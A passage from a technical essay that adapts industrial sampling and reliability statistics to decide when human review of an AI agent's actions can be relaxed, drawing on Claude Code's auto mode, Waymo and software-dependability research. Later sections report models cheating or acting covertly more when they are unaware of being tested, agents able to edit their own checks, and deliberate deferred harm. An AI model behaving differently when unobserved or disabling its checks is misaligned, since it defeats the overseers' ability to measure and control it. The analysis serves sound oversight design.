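| Normal | Switching score of at least 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 lot rejected | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 lots in a row accepted | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 lots rejected | Stop inspection |

When inspection stops, the customer accepts no more lots based on a sample until the producer improves the process. Basic CSP-1 has no such step, so a bad agent could keep moving between full and sampled review indefinitely, taking up reviewers' time. With i at 138 and f at 10%, ASTM's version requires the supplier to fix the process if inspectors find another defect after 543 or more items of continuous screening, and it lets the customer refuse further items until that happens. An agent's owner should have a similar rule, so that a long period of full review leads to repairs.

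The January 2026 edition of the standard added skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors accept some lots without checking them. Under ISO's rules, the producer must have a satisfactory quality system and the previous ten lots must have met set criteria. Inspectors then check two lots in every five, chosen at random. For an agent, a whole task makes a better lot than a day, because skipping whole days could leave a sudden change unseen for several days.

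ISO says the scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to keep quality up. The people who build and maintain an agent might feel that pressure if a rejected lot costs them money or delays a release, but the agent itself does not. The standard also requires each producer and production process to be treated separately, so an owner shouldn't pool results from two agents to qualify both for less review.

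### Which rules suit agents

*MIL-STD-1916* sets three conditions for continuous sampling: the product must be moving, there must be enough space, equipment and staff nearby to inspect everything when necessary, and the process must produce stable quality or be able to. An agent's stream of actions meets the first condition. ASTM adds that inspection must be fairly quick and easy, which is true of a refund but may not be of a large software change.

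Staffing is harder because the 0.5% agent needs 38 checks a day on average but 200 on some days. An owner with ten such agents can share reviewers among them, since on average only one is under full review at a time and the total is about 380 checks a day. If a faulty model update affects all ten at once, the total jumps to 2,000. Under ASTM's practice, when full inspection is required, product flow slows or stops until the screening crew is ready. Agents should likewise hold their actions until a reviewer is free. If the owner can't accept that delay, the plan won't reliably return to full review.

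Under the military standard, sampling ends when production stops for more than three operating days or when production conditions are no longer stable. Sampled review of an agent should likewise end when the agent gets a new model or prompt.

The biggest difference from a factory is that an agent's unreviewed actions have already taken effect. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, an inspector who finds a critical defect during sampling must go back and inspect everything produced since the last sound item in the sample. Those items may still be on site. Reviewers can search an agent's log in the same way, which is worth doing for actions that people can reverse, such as changes to a draft or a customer record. If the agent has already sent a message or deleted a database, reviewers can only find out how much damage it did.

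Some irreversible actions can wait, so they can still be grouped into a lot and sampled before they take effect. The software could hold a day's payments until evening, release them if a sample has no errors, and otherwise send them all for review. The sample must be large, though, because if four of the day's 200 payments are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 65% chance of missing all four.

The industrial standards are stricter about critical defects, which ASTM defines as those likely to make a product unsafe or stop a major item, such as a ship or aircraft, from working. ASTM bars CSP-2, CSP-T and its other relaxed single-level plan, CSP-V, for such defects, and lets the customer demand inspection of every unit. Agent actions should likewise be sorted by the harm a failure could do before a plan is chosen. Sampling suits actions that are frequent, easy to check and possible to undo.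 Deletions, large payments and other irreversible actions should stay under full review, because at a 10% sampling rate nine in ten failures go through unreviewed.

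## Staged rollout gates and changes to the agent

Software companies usually release a new version in a staged rollout. In the first stage, called a canary release, they send a small random share of requests, perhaps 1%, to the new version. Another random share of the same size stays on the old version as a control group. The two groups run at the same time because requests vary by hour and by day. Engineers compare the groups' error rates and response times, and if the new version does no worse, they expand it to 5% of requests, then 25%, then all of them. If the result is unclear, they hold the rollout at its current stage. If the new version does worse, they roll back to the old one, which usually takes minutes.

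This works well on busy websites because they produce so much data. With a million requests a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000 of them. If the new version's error rate is 2% and the old one's is 0.5%, software will count about 200 errors in the canary on the first day, compared with about 50 in the same number of requests to the old version.

For the agent in the worked example, 1% of the work is two actions a day. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 0.5% one by comparing two groups takes roughly 940 reviewed actions in each group, at the owner's usual risks. A canary with 10% of the work would need 47 days to reach that number, and an even split would need more than nine days. The test against a fixed limit takes 460 actions in total, so it suits a small operation better. A simultaneous control is worth the extra reviews mainly when the work is changing, because an old baseline is then misleading.

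### Gates for an agent

An agent's owner can also reduce review in stages, based on the type of action, the user group and how easily people can undo a mistake. An early gate might reduce review of internal notes, which only staff read, and a late one might reduce review of refunds to new customers. Each gate needs a written scope, a test with stated risks of error, a person who authorises the change and a condition for restoring review.

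Some users of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's commands in place of a person, have decided for themselves which work still needs human review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who still checks every step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro uses it for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. They decide based on how bad a mistake would be and whether someone else would have to deal with it, and none of them cites a failure rate.

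### Dividing one risk among four gates

Suppose the owner wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly opening any of four gates. If each gate can open independently of the others, the owner can give each one a share of the 5%. The chance of at least one false pass is never more than the sum of the shares, even if the results are related. It makes sense to give the smallest shares to the actions that can do most harm:

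| Gate | Share of the risk | Actions needed | Failures allowed | 0.5% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal notes | 2% | 598 | 5 | 92% |
| Changes to customer records | 1.5% | 621 | 5 | 91% |
| Replies to customers | 1% | 725 | 6 | 93% |
| Refunds | 0.5% | 779 | 6 | 90% |

Each row gives the shortest fixed-length test that keeps a 2% agent's chance of passing within that row's share and still passes at least 90% of good agents. Together, the four tests need 2,723 actions, which would take almost 14 days even if the types of action came up in the right proportions. Good agents also fail more often overall. An agent at 0.5% on all four types has only a 69% chance of passing every gate, though failing one gate keeps only that type of action under review.

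The owner can avoid dividing the risk by opening the gates in a fixed order. Suppose the agent is good at notes and record changes but bad at replies and refunds. The first possible false pass is at the replies gate, and the agent can't reach the refunds gate without it. The chance of any false pass is therefore no more than the risk at the replies gate. The same argument holds whichever task is the first that the agent is bad at, so each gate can use the full 5%, and four 460-action tests are enough.

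This saves about 900 actions, but an agent that fails a gate must stop there and can't skip ahead or try again. In practice developers will want to fix the agent and retry, so the owner has to reserve some of the 5% for retries in advance.

### Auto mode's rollout

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team subscribers, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. The company still advised using it in isolated environments. From August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

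The August decision rested on four kinds of evidence. Two were the 1,053-tester study and the comparison of flagged sessions. The third was red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Using unseen attacks was the right choice, because a fix may work only on the examples that prompted it.

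The last was a test of prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

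Anthropic concluded that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it had tested. The announcement gives no required catch rate, sample size or tolerated risk, so readers can judge the evidence but can't check it against set criteria. Unlike a canary release, the rollout was staged by subscription plan, and people in the preview had chosen to use the feature, so they were not a random sample. The published figures cover only Claude Code, but the October stage extended auto mode to other apps, where people may give agents different work.

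In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier blocked 2% of actions at random, three consecutive blocks would occur about once in 128,000 actions, and twenty blocks would take a session of about 1,000. The limits therefore mostly catch an agent that keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks. Dangerous commands that the classifier allows don't count toward them. After the fallback, a person decides what to approve, and in the tester study people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. However, someone whose agent has just hit a limit may look more carefully.

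### Waymo loses freeways but keeps city streets

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) closed one rollout gate for Waymo's driverless taxis and left another open. On November 11, 2026, it barred them from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the agency cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The repeated entries into work zones had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and the DMV called them an imminent hazard.

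Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the company's second such pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). City rides continued, as did testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). Freeway driving therefore returned to an earlier stage of the rollout, in which a person supervises.

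Press accounts of the order give no failure rate or numerical threshold. Three cars in a closure could mean that Waymo's cars enter one closure in ten or one in ten thousand. That is far too little evidence for a promotion, but it can be enough for a demotion, because the failures shared a known cause, a fix had already failed and road workers were at risk.

The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A statistical version of that condition would count closures rather than miles, since a car can drive thousands of miles without encountering one. Showing at 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1% of closures would take 299 closures in a row without an entry. Some of these closures could be simulated if the simulations resembled real ones.

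### What voids earlier evidence

An agent's record is evidence about one version doing one kind of work. Changing the underlying model invalidates the whole record, since any behaviour may have changed. Changing the prompt usually does too, because a sentence added to improve refund handling can also change how the agent writes to customers. Adding a tool invalidates the record for tasks where the agent might use it, including tasks it used to do well without it. When the agent takes on a new type of task, its record remains valid for the old tasks but provides almost no evidence about the new one.

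When an agent takes on new work, its average score can hide a specific weakness. The pilot in *The Digital Apprentice* moved an AI adviser to unfamiliar topics within the same profession. Its mean quality score, as judged by another model, fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear, realistic next step was just 0.770. The paper also distinguishes three causes of falling scores, each with its own remedy. If the agent has got worse, the owner should roll it back. If the expert it imitates now works differently, the agent needs new examples. If the scoring rules have changed, someone must rescore the old records before comparing them with the new ones.

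The simplest policy after a change is a full restart, in which the agent returns to full review and repeats the 460-action test. This takes a little over two days. That is little extra review for one update, but if updates come every week, about a third of the agent's work will be under full review.

Owners may prefer to keep the old data but give it less weight, but this can make a worse agent much more likely to pass. Suppose the old version failed eight times in 2,000 actions, and the owner counts each old action as a tenth of a new one. In the betting test, the new version would start with a stake of 6.8 instead of 1 and could pass after 72 clean actions instead of 198. If the update has raised the failure rate to 2%, the agent's chance of passing is about 34% instead of 5%.

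The discount is a guess that updates seldom do harm, and an owner with a long history of updates can replace it with a measured rate. If one update in 25 has made the agent bad, and good versions always pass eventually, about 1.4% of the versions that pass this discounted test will be bad. Some owners would accept that rate, but it is an average over updates, and the test gives little protection against a particular bad one.

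A short comparison test often makes better use of reviewers' time. The owner runs both versions on the same 1,000 recorded requests without carrying out their proposed actions, and reviewers look only at the cases where those actions differ. Identical actions are either both sound or both failures, so they can't affect the comparison. Suppose the versions differ on 40 requests, and the new version alone fails on nine of them while the old version alone fails on two. If the two were equally reliable, there would be a 3.3% chance of a split at least this bad for the new version. The new version's estimated failure rate is 0.7 percentage points higher, for example 1.2% instead of 0.5%.

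If the new version fails on none of the 1,000 requests that the old one handled correctly, its failure rate is at most 0.3 percentage points above the old one's, at 95% confidence. The old version's record can then support the new version, with 0.3 percentage points added to the upper bound on the failure rate. The method suits actions that software can compare exactly, such as refund amounts. It is less useful for written replies because two versions will almost never use the same words. Long tasks still need a live test because recorded requests can't show how a customer would have answered a different first message.

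### Tracking growth is not demonstrating reliability

While developers are still fixing an agent, its failure rate should be falling, so the reliability growth methods in the Department of Defense handbook fit better than a demonstration test. In J. T. Duane's method, the engineer divides the total test time by the number of failures so far and plots the result against total test time, with both scales logarithmic. If the points lie near a straight line, its slope m measures how fast the equipment is improving. Multiplying the average failure rate so far by (1 − m) then gives an estimate of the current rate.

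In the handbook's example, engineers tested three systems for a combined 1,000 hours and made design changes after failures. The average time between failures rose from 33 hours at the first check to 45 at the last. The slope was about 0.16, so the estimated current time between failures was 53 hours. This estimate is higher than the 45-hour average because the average includes the early failures.

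The AMSAA model, named after a US Army analysis agency, puts the same idea in statistical form. The expected number of failures by time t is λt^β, and its derivative, λβt^(β−1), is the current failure rate. Reliability is improving if β is below 1, constant if β equals 1 and worsening if β is above 1. Unlike Duane's graph, the model gives a confidence interval. In the handbook's example, a system failed 15 times in 1,000 hours, an average of 67 hours between failures. The estimate of β was 0.45, which put the current average time between failures at 149 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from 92 to 269.

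If an agent has 20 failures in its first 2,000 actions and β is 0.5, its average failure rate is 1% but its estimated current rate is 0.5%. This doesn't demonstrate a 0.5% rate, because the estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and reviewers who gradually stop paying attention produce the same curve as an agent that improves. A new model can also change the failure rate suddenly. When reliability growth jumps, the handbook advises fitting the data before and after the jump separately.

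The growth curve is more useful for deciding when to begin the demonstration test. An agent with a 1% error rate has only an even chance of passing the 460-action test, so an owner should keep fixing the agent while its curve is still near 1%. Once the curve suggests an error rate of 0.5%, the developers freeze the agent and start the test with all counts at zero.

### Detecting a decline after loosening

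After a pass, the owner needs a test that looks for trouble and isn't swayed by months of good results. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this. It works like a sequential probability ratio test turned around, with one extra rule:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each reviewed action, add 1.386 for a failure or subtract 0.0152 for a clean action.
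3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If it reaches the alarm threshold, return to full review.

The amounts are the same as in the earlier test for 0.5% and 2%, with the signs reversed. Step 3 keeps the chart sensitive to new failures by preventing a long clean run from offsetting them. Without it, 1,000 clean actions would push the score to −15, and it would take 11 failures in quick succession to bring it back above zero.

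Suppose the threshold is 3 and the agent fails at reviewed actions 40, 70, 130 and 160. The first failure raises the score from zero to 1.39. By action 70 the score has fallen to 0.95, and the second failure raises it to 2.33. It reaches 2.82 after the third failure, just below the threshold, and 3.77 after the fourth, which triggers an alarm. If the failures had been 100 actions apart, the score would have returned to zero before each one and never exceeded 1.39.

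A CUSUM is described by its average time between false alarms while the agent is still good and its average delay before an alarm once the agent is bad. The table gives both, assuming that reviewers check 10% of the agent's work, or 20 actions a day, and that the score is at zero when the failure rate rises.

| Threshold | Reviewed actions between false alarms (0.5% agent) | In days | Reviewed actions to catch a 2% agent | In days |
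|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any failure) | 200 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 2 | about 1,040 | 52 | 125 | 6 |
| 3 | about 3,500 | 175 | 200 | 10 |
| 4 | about 10,000 | 500 | 275 | 14 |

The first row is the same as returning to full inspection after a single failure. Higher thresholds make false alarms much rarer and add only a few days to the delay, but most of the agent's failures go unreviewed during those days. The delay also grows if reviewers miss failures. If they miss half of the failures they look at, a threshold of 3 takes about 34 days to raise the alarm instead of 10.

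### Why demotion should be easier than promotion

At the example's invented prices, a false alarm costs about $210, because it sends a good agent back to full review for a 460-action test. A bad agent that stays on 10% sampling costs the owner $180 a day more than full review would. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds under $3 a day in false alarms and saves almost $700 each time the agent turns bad. The lower threshold is cheaper if the agent turns bad more than about once every eight months, which seems likely when its model changes several times a year.

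One mistake also takes longer to discover than the other. A good agent demoted by accident can soon prove itself again under full review, but a bad agent under sampled review can stay in place much longer. The system in *The Digital Apprentice* accounts for this difference by demoting a skill automatically when the correction rate is too high or the agent meets work unlike what it has seen. The agent must then meet the full promotion criteria again and receive a new approval.

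Demotion can be too easy, though. If every small fluctuation brings review back, reviewers will be constantly on call and may stop taking alarms seriously. A threshold chosen from both averages avoids this better than a rule that reacts to any bad day.

### Does behaviour under review predict behaviour without it?

Every test so far assumes that the agent will fail as often under reduced review as it did during the test. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, because the agent doesn't detect that it is making them. The assumption is less safe for failures that involve something like a choice, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, if the agent can detect when someone is checking.

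Recent models consider whether they are being evaluated. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which presents those findings, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

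A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not act on it, and there is much less evidence about the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 estimates neither the direction nor the size of any change in behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

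A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much an agent's behaviour might change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment chosen because the model cheats there. If an agent's failures at work followed the same ratio, one that failed on 0.5% of actions under review would fail on 2.4% without it, and a correctly run test would have passed an unacceptable agent.

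An owner can look for such a difference before loosening review. All actions stay under review, but the software describes the approval step to the agent in a random half of its tasks and omits it in the other half. Reviewers judge both halves without knowing which is which. Collecting about 940 actions in each half takes a little over nine days, and the owner could then reliably tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 0.5%. Finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may still notice the delay while its actions wait for approval. The software can hide that clue by adding similar delays after review is loosened, though this makes the agent somewhat slower.

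## Severe failures too rare to test for

The tests described so far count a slightly wrong refund and a deleted customer database as one failure each. Suppose a severe failure costs $100,000. Checking every action at $1 each breaks even if one action in 100,000 is a severe failure. An agent that fails severely once in 10,000 actions has a 95% chance of completing the 460-action test without a severe failure. If its owner then drops review, severe failures will cost $2,000 a day on average, ten times as much as checking everything.

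By the rule of three, each tenfold cut in the tolerated rate needs ten times as many clean actions:

| Rate to exclude at 95% confidence | Clean actions needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4.1 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 41 years |

A sequential test can't shorten this. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter clean run, so a test that passed agents sooner would exceed the allowed risk of false loosening. Sequential tests save time here only by rejecting bad agents early. The betting test, which again bets on a failure rate of a quarter of the limit, needs about 400,000 clean actions.

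Good agents may also fail such a test. An agent that commits a severe failure once in a million actions, on average, has a 26% chance of committing at least one in 300,000 actions. A plan that allows one failure would pass 92% of such agents, but it takes six and a half years. Few owners will keep the same model, prompt and tools for that long, and any change weakens the earlier evidence.

Even passing the test leaves a lot of risk. Taneja and Weber warn that a limit on the failure rate per action is a poor guide to the risk over a long period of unattended work, and advise owners to start from the number of failures they could tolerate in that period. An agent with a severe failure rate of 1 in 100,000 actions that takes 73,000 actions a year has a 52% chance of at least one severe failure a year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 7 million, and demonstrating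 that rate would take 300 years of operation without a severe failure.

### The limits of testing software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Civil airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show that a particular system meets the requirement.

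In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a very rare failure. A single system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

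Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't remove the problem. When Butler and Finelli extended the reliability growth curves of six experimental programs to the required level, they estimated that the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. After the 40th failure of one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated time between failures. After the 130th, the ratio was 70.

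Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a perfect record says about the future. Suppose an observer starts out favouring no failure rate over any other and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a thousand clean hours give only an even chance of another thousand. In the worked example, 300,000 clean actions would give an even chance of another 300,000, and a 95% chance of about 15,800 more, or 79 days' work. This is consistent with the 95% bound because the record makes rates above 1 in 100,000 implausible but fits many rates a little below that. At those rates, a second run of the same length would probably contain a failure.

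An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger position. In the simplest version of their model, prior belief counts as b hours of clean operation. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another b + t₀ hours without one. If the requirement is a million hours and the tester can test for only a thousand, the observer's prior belief must be equivalent to 999,000 hours of clean operation, so almost all the final confidence comes from before the test.

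An agent that takes 200 actions a day is slow by software standards, so simulation can test it much faster than deployment can. If a simulated action takes a minute, 100 machines can run 300,000 of them in about two days. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for slow systems, but note that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. What the tests can show is then limited by doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator leaves out the conditions that trigger a severe failure, no number of clean simulated actions will reduce that 5%. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed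 to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious outcomes are much easier to test. By the same formula, showing that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers would take about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

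Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that the human benchmark for the same areas predicts. They were in three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is exact, the reduction in these more serious crashes is at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

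The company compiled these figures itself, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The institute also warned that federal data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive.

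Waymo's record therefore shows that, for injuries and serious injuries, its cars are safer than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the cities where it has driven most of its miles. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow. The comparison also doesn't show that the cars are safer than sober, attentive drivers.

Deaths alone are still too rare to test for. Waymo combines them with serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock use, only about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

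Data from a deployed fleet also arrive too late to inform the decision to deploy it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) answers an objection that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, and a fleet that size is already in mass operation. Similarly, a software company with thousands of customers could have its agents complete 300,000 actions in a day, but if nobody reviews those actions first, the customers bear the risk while the company collects the evidence.

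### Adding the record to prior claims

Strigini finds it more realistic to ask how much operation adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody would build a car without taking precautions. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate this. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. The conservative version requires only a partial claim, such as "we are 90% sure that the severe failure rate is no more than 1 in a million". The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that claim would give after the data come in.

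Suppose an owner makes that claim and wants 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million, where a clean record is least likely among the rates the claim covers. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000, where an unacceptable agent is hardest to detect. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the claimed rate and p the limit, the odds that the agent is within the limit after n clean actions are at least

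θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n.

The odds start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 83,000 clean actions. That is 14 months instead of four years. Other starting claims give very different answers:

| Prior confidence in 1 in a million | Clean actions for 95% confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 4.5 years |
| 80% | 173,000 | 2.4 years |
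| 90% | 83,000 | 14 months |
| 94% | 21,000 | 3.5 months |
| 95% | none | none |

Two experts could read the same design documents and choose 80% and 94%, and the one who chose 80% would ask for eight times as much evidence. The failure rate in the owner's initial claim must also be lower than the limit. If the owner is 90% sure only that the rate is no more than the limit of 1 in 100,000, the most pessimistic prior puts all its weight right around that limit, and no clean record can raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%.

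A claim that a failure is impossible can be more useful. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good engineering practice is evidence of this "probability of perfection", because it aims to remove faults altogether. Suppose an owner is 90% sure that an agent has no way to delete the customer database. After any long run without a deletion, the chance of another equally long one is at least 97%, however the remaining 10% is distributed. An observer with no prior knowledge would put that chance at 50%.

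One source for the 90% is a record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that a development method will succeed again as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded in all n previous attempts and the observer started with no opinion. An owner would need eight successes to reach 90%. But each success must be an agent with a severe failure rate below 1 in a million, and confirming that for just one agent from its record takes about 3 million clean actions. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

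### Separate rules for severe actions

An owner can avoid much of this problem by setting a different threshold for each level of severity. Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 types and propose tolerating failure rates from 10% for documentation and tests down to 2% for business logic and merging code. Thirteen of the types always need human review, however good the agent's record. These include running code fetched from the internet, reading credentials, deleting data and deploying software.

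Keeping human review for the dangerous types of action may interrupt operators less often than expected. In one trial, an agent installed and tried out 53 published skills, and full review would have interrupted the operator 170 times. Letting ordinary shell commands through without review would have left 25 interruptions, or about one for every two skills. The agent tried a permanently restricted action with 23 of the skills, and the software stopped it every time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such attempts the software would stop is 85% to 100%.

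This approach is weakest at recognising severe actions. Taneja and Weber's software classifies one command at a time. It missed all three test cases in which the agent downloads a script in one step and runs it in a later one, because each step looks harmless alone. It recognised an average of 52% of dangerous commands across eight ways of rewording them. An owner who relies on severity classes should therefore also test the classifier on both obvious and disguised examples.

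Permanent review also doesn't reduce the severe failure rate to zero. If reviewers catch half of the severe failures, the rate falls by half. When such failures are extremely rare, reviewers may go years without seeing one, so planted failures are especially useful.

### Milder failures as evidence

Another approach is to count milder failures, which are common enough to measure. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, argued that regulators might look at crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. He read Kalra and Paddock's graph as showing that a million miles would then be enough.

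For an agent, the equivalent might be a near-miss, such as a permission check blocking an attempt to delete the wrong records. If one near-miss in 100 would have become a severe failure, an owner could show that the severe failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 by showing that the near-miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. That takes 15 days instead of four years.

This inference depends on the "one in 100" ratio, which can change. Waymo's cars were in three serious crashes, but would have been in about ten if serious crashes had fallen in proportion to injury crashes. Assuming a fixed ratio would have overestimated serious crashes here, but it could easily have underestimated them. A new driver changes the mix of crashes as well as the number. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark predicted, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

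Near-misses are probably less informative for software than for cars. Littlewood and Strigini note that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, without the gradual build-up of stress that often gives warning in mechanical systems. An agent might never come close to deleting a database until it receives a particular message with that instruction. The absence of near-misses is therefore weak evidence that severe failures are rare, though any near-miss that does occur is good evidence that something is wrong and deserves investigation.

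### Limits on damage

Of these replies, limiting the damage changes the calculation most, because it raises the break-even failure rate, which is the price of a check divided by the cost of a failure. If a failure can cost $100,000, the owner needs to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If software caps the loss at $1,000, the limit becomes 1 in 1,000 and the test takes 15 days. With a $100 cap, the limit is 1%, as at the start of the worked example. Spending caps, backups, delays before permanent deletion and narrow permissions can all limit the loss.

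The owner needs to cap the daily total as well as each action, because an agent could issue 200 bad refunds of $500 in a day and lose the same $100,000. Some harm has no practical cap. For example, once an agent has sent a patient's records to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

The cap itself must also work. A spending limit, unlike the agent, is simple enough for engineers to examine and test thoroughly. But the agent must not be able to change or disable the limit. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with command-line access could edit the settings that install their own software's checks.

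Multiplying the failure rates of combined protections can understate the risk. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 actions and an automatic check misses one mistake in 100, the combined rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the check works equally well on the cases that confuse the agent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the check misses one in five of the agent's dangerous mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 5,000.

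### Relying on what a model cannot do

The hardest severe failures to test for are those that a model might commit deliberately, since it could behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this risk for the company's own models. It considers how likely a model is to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

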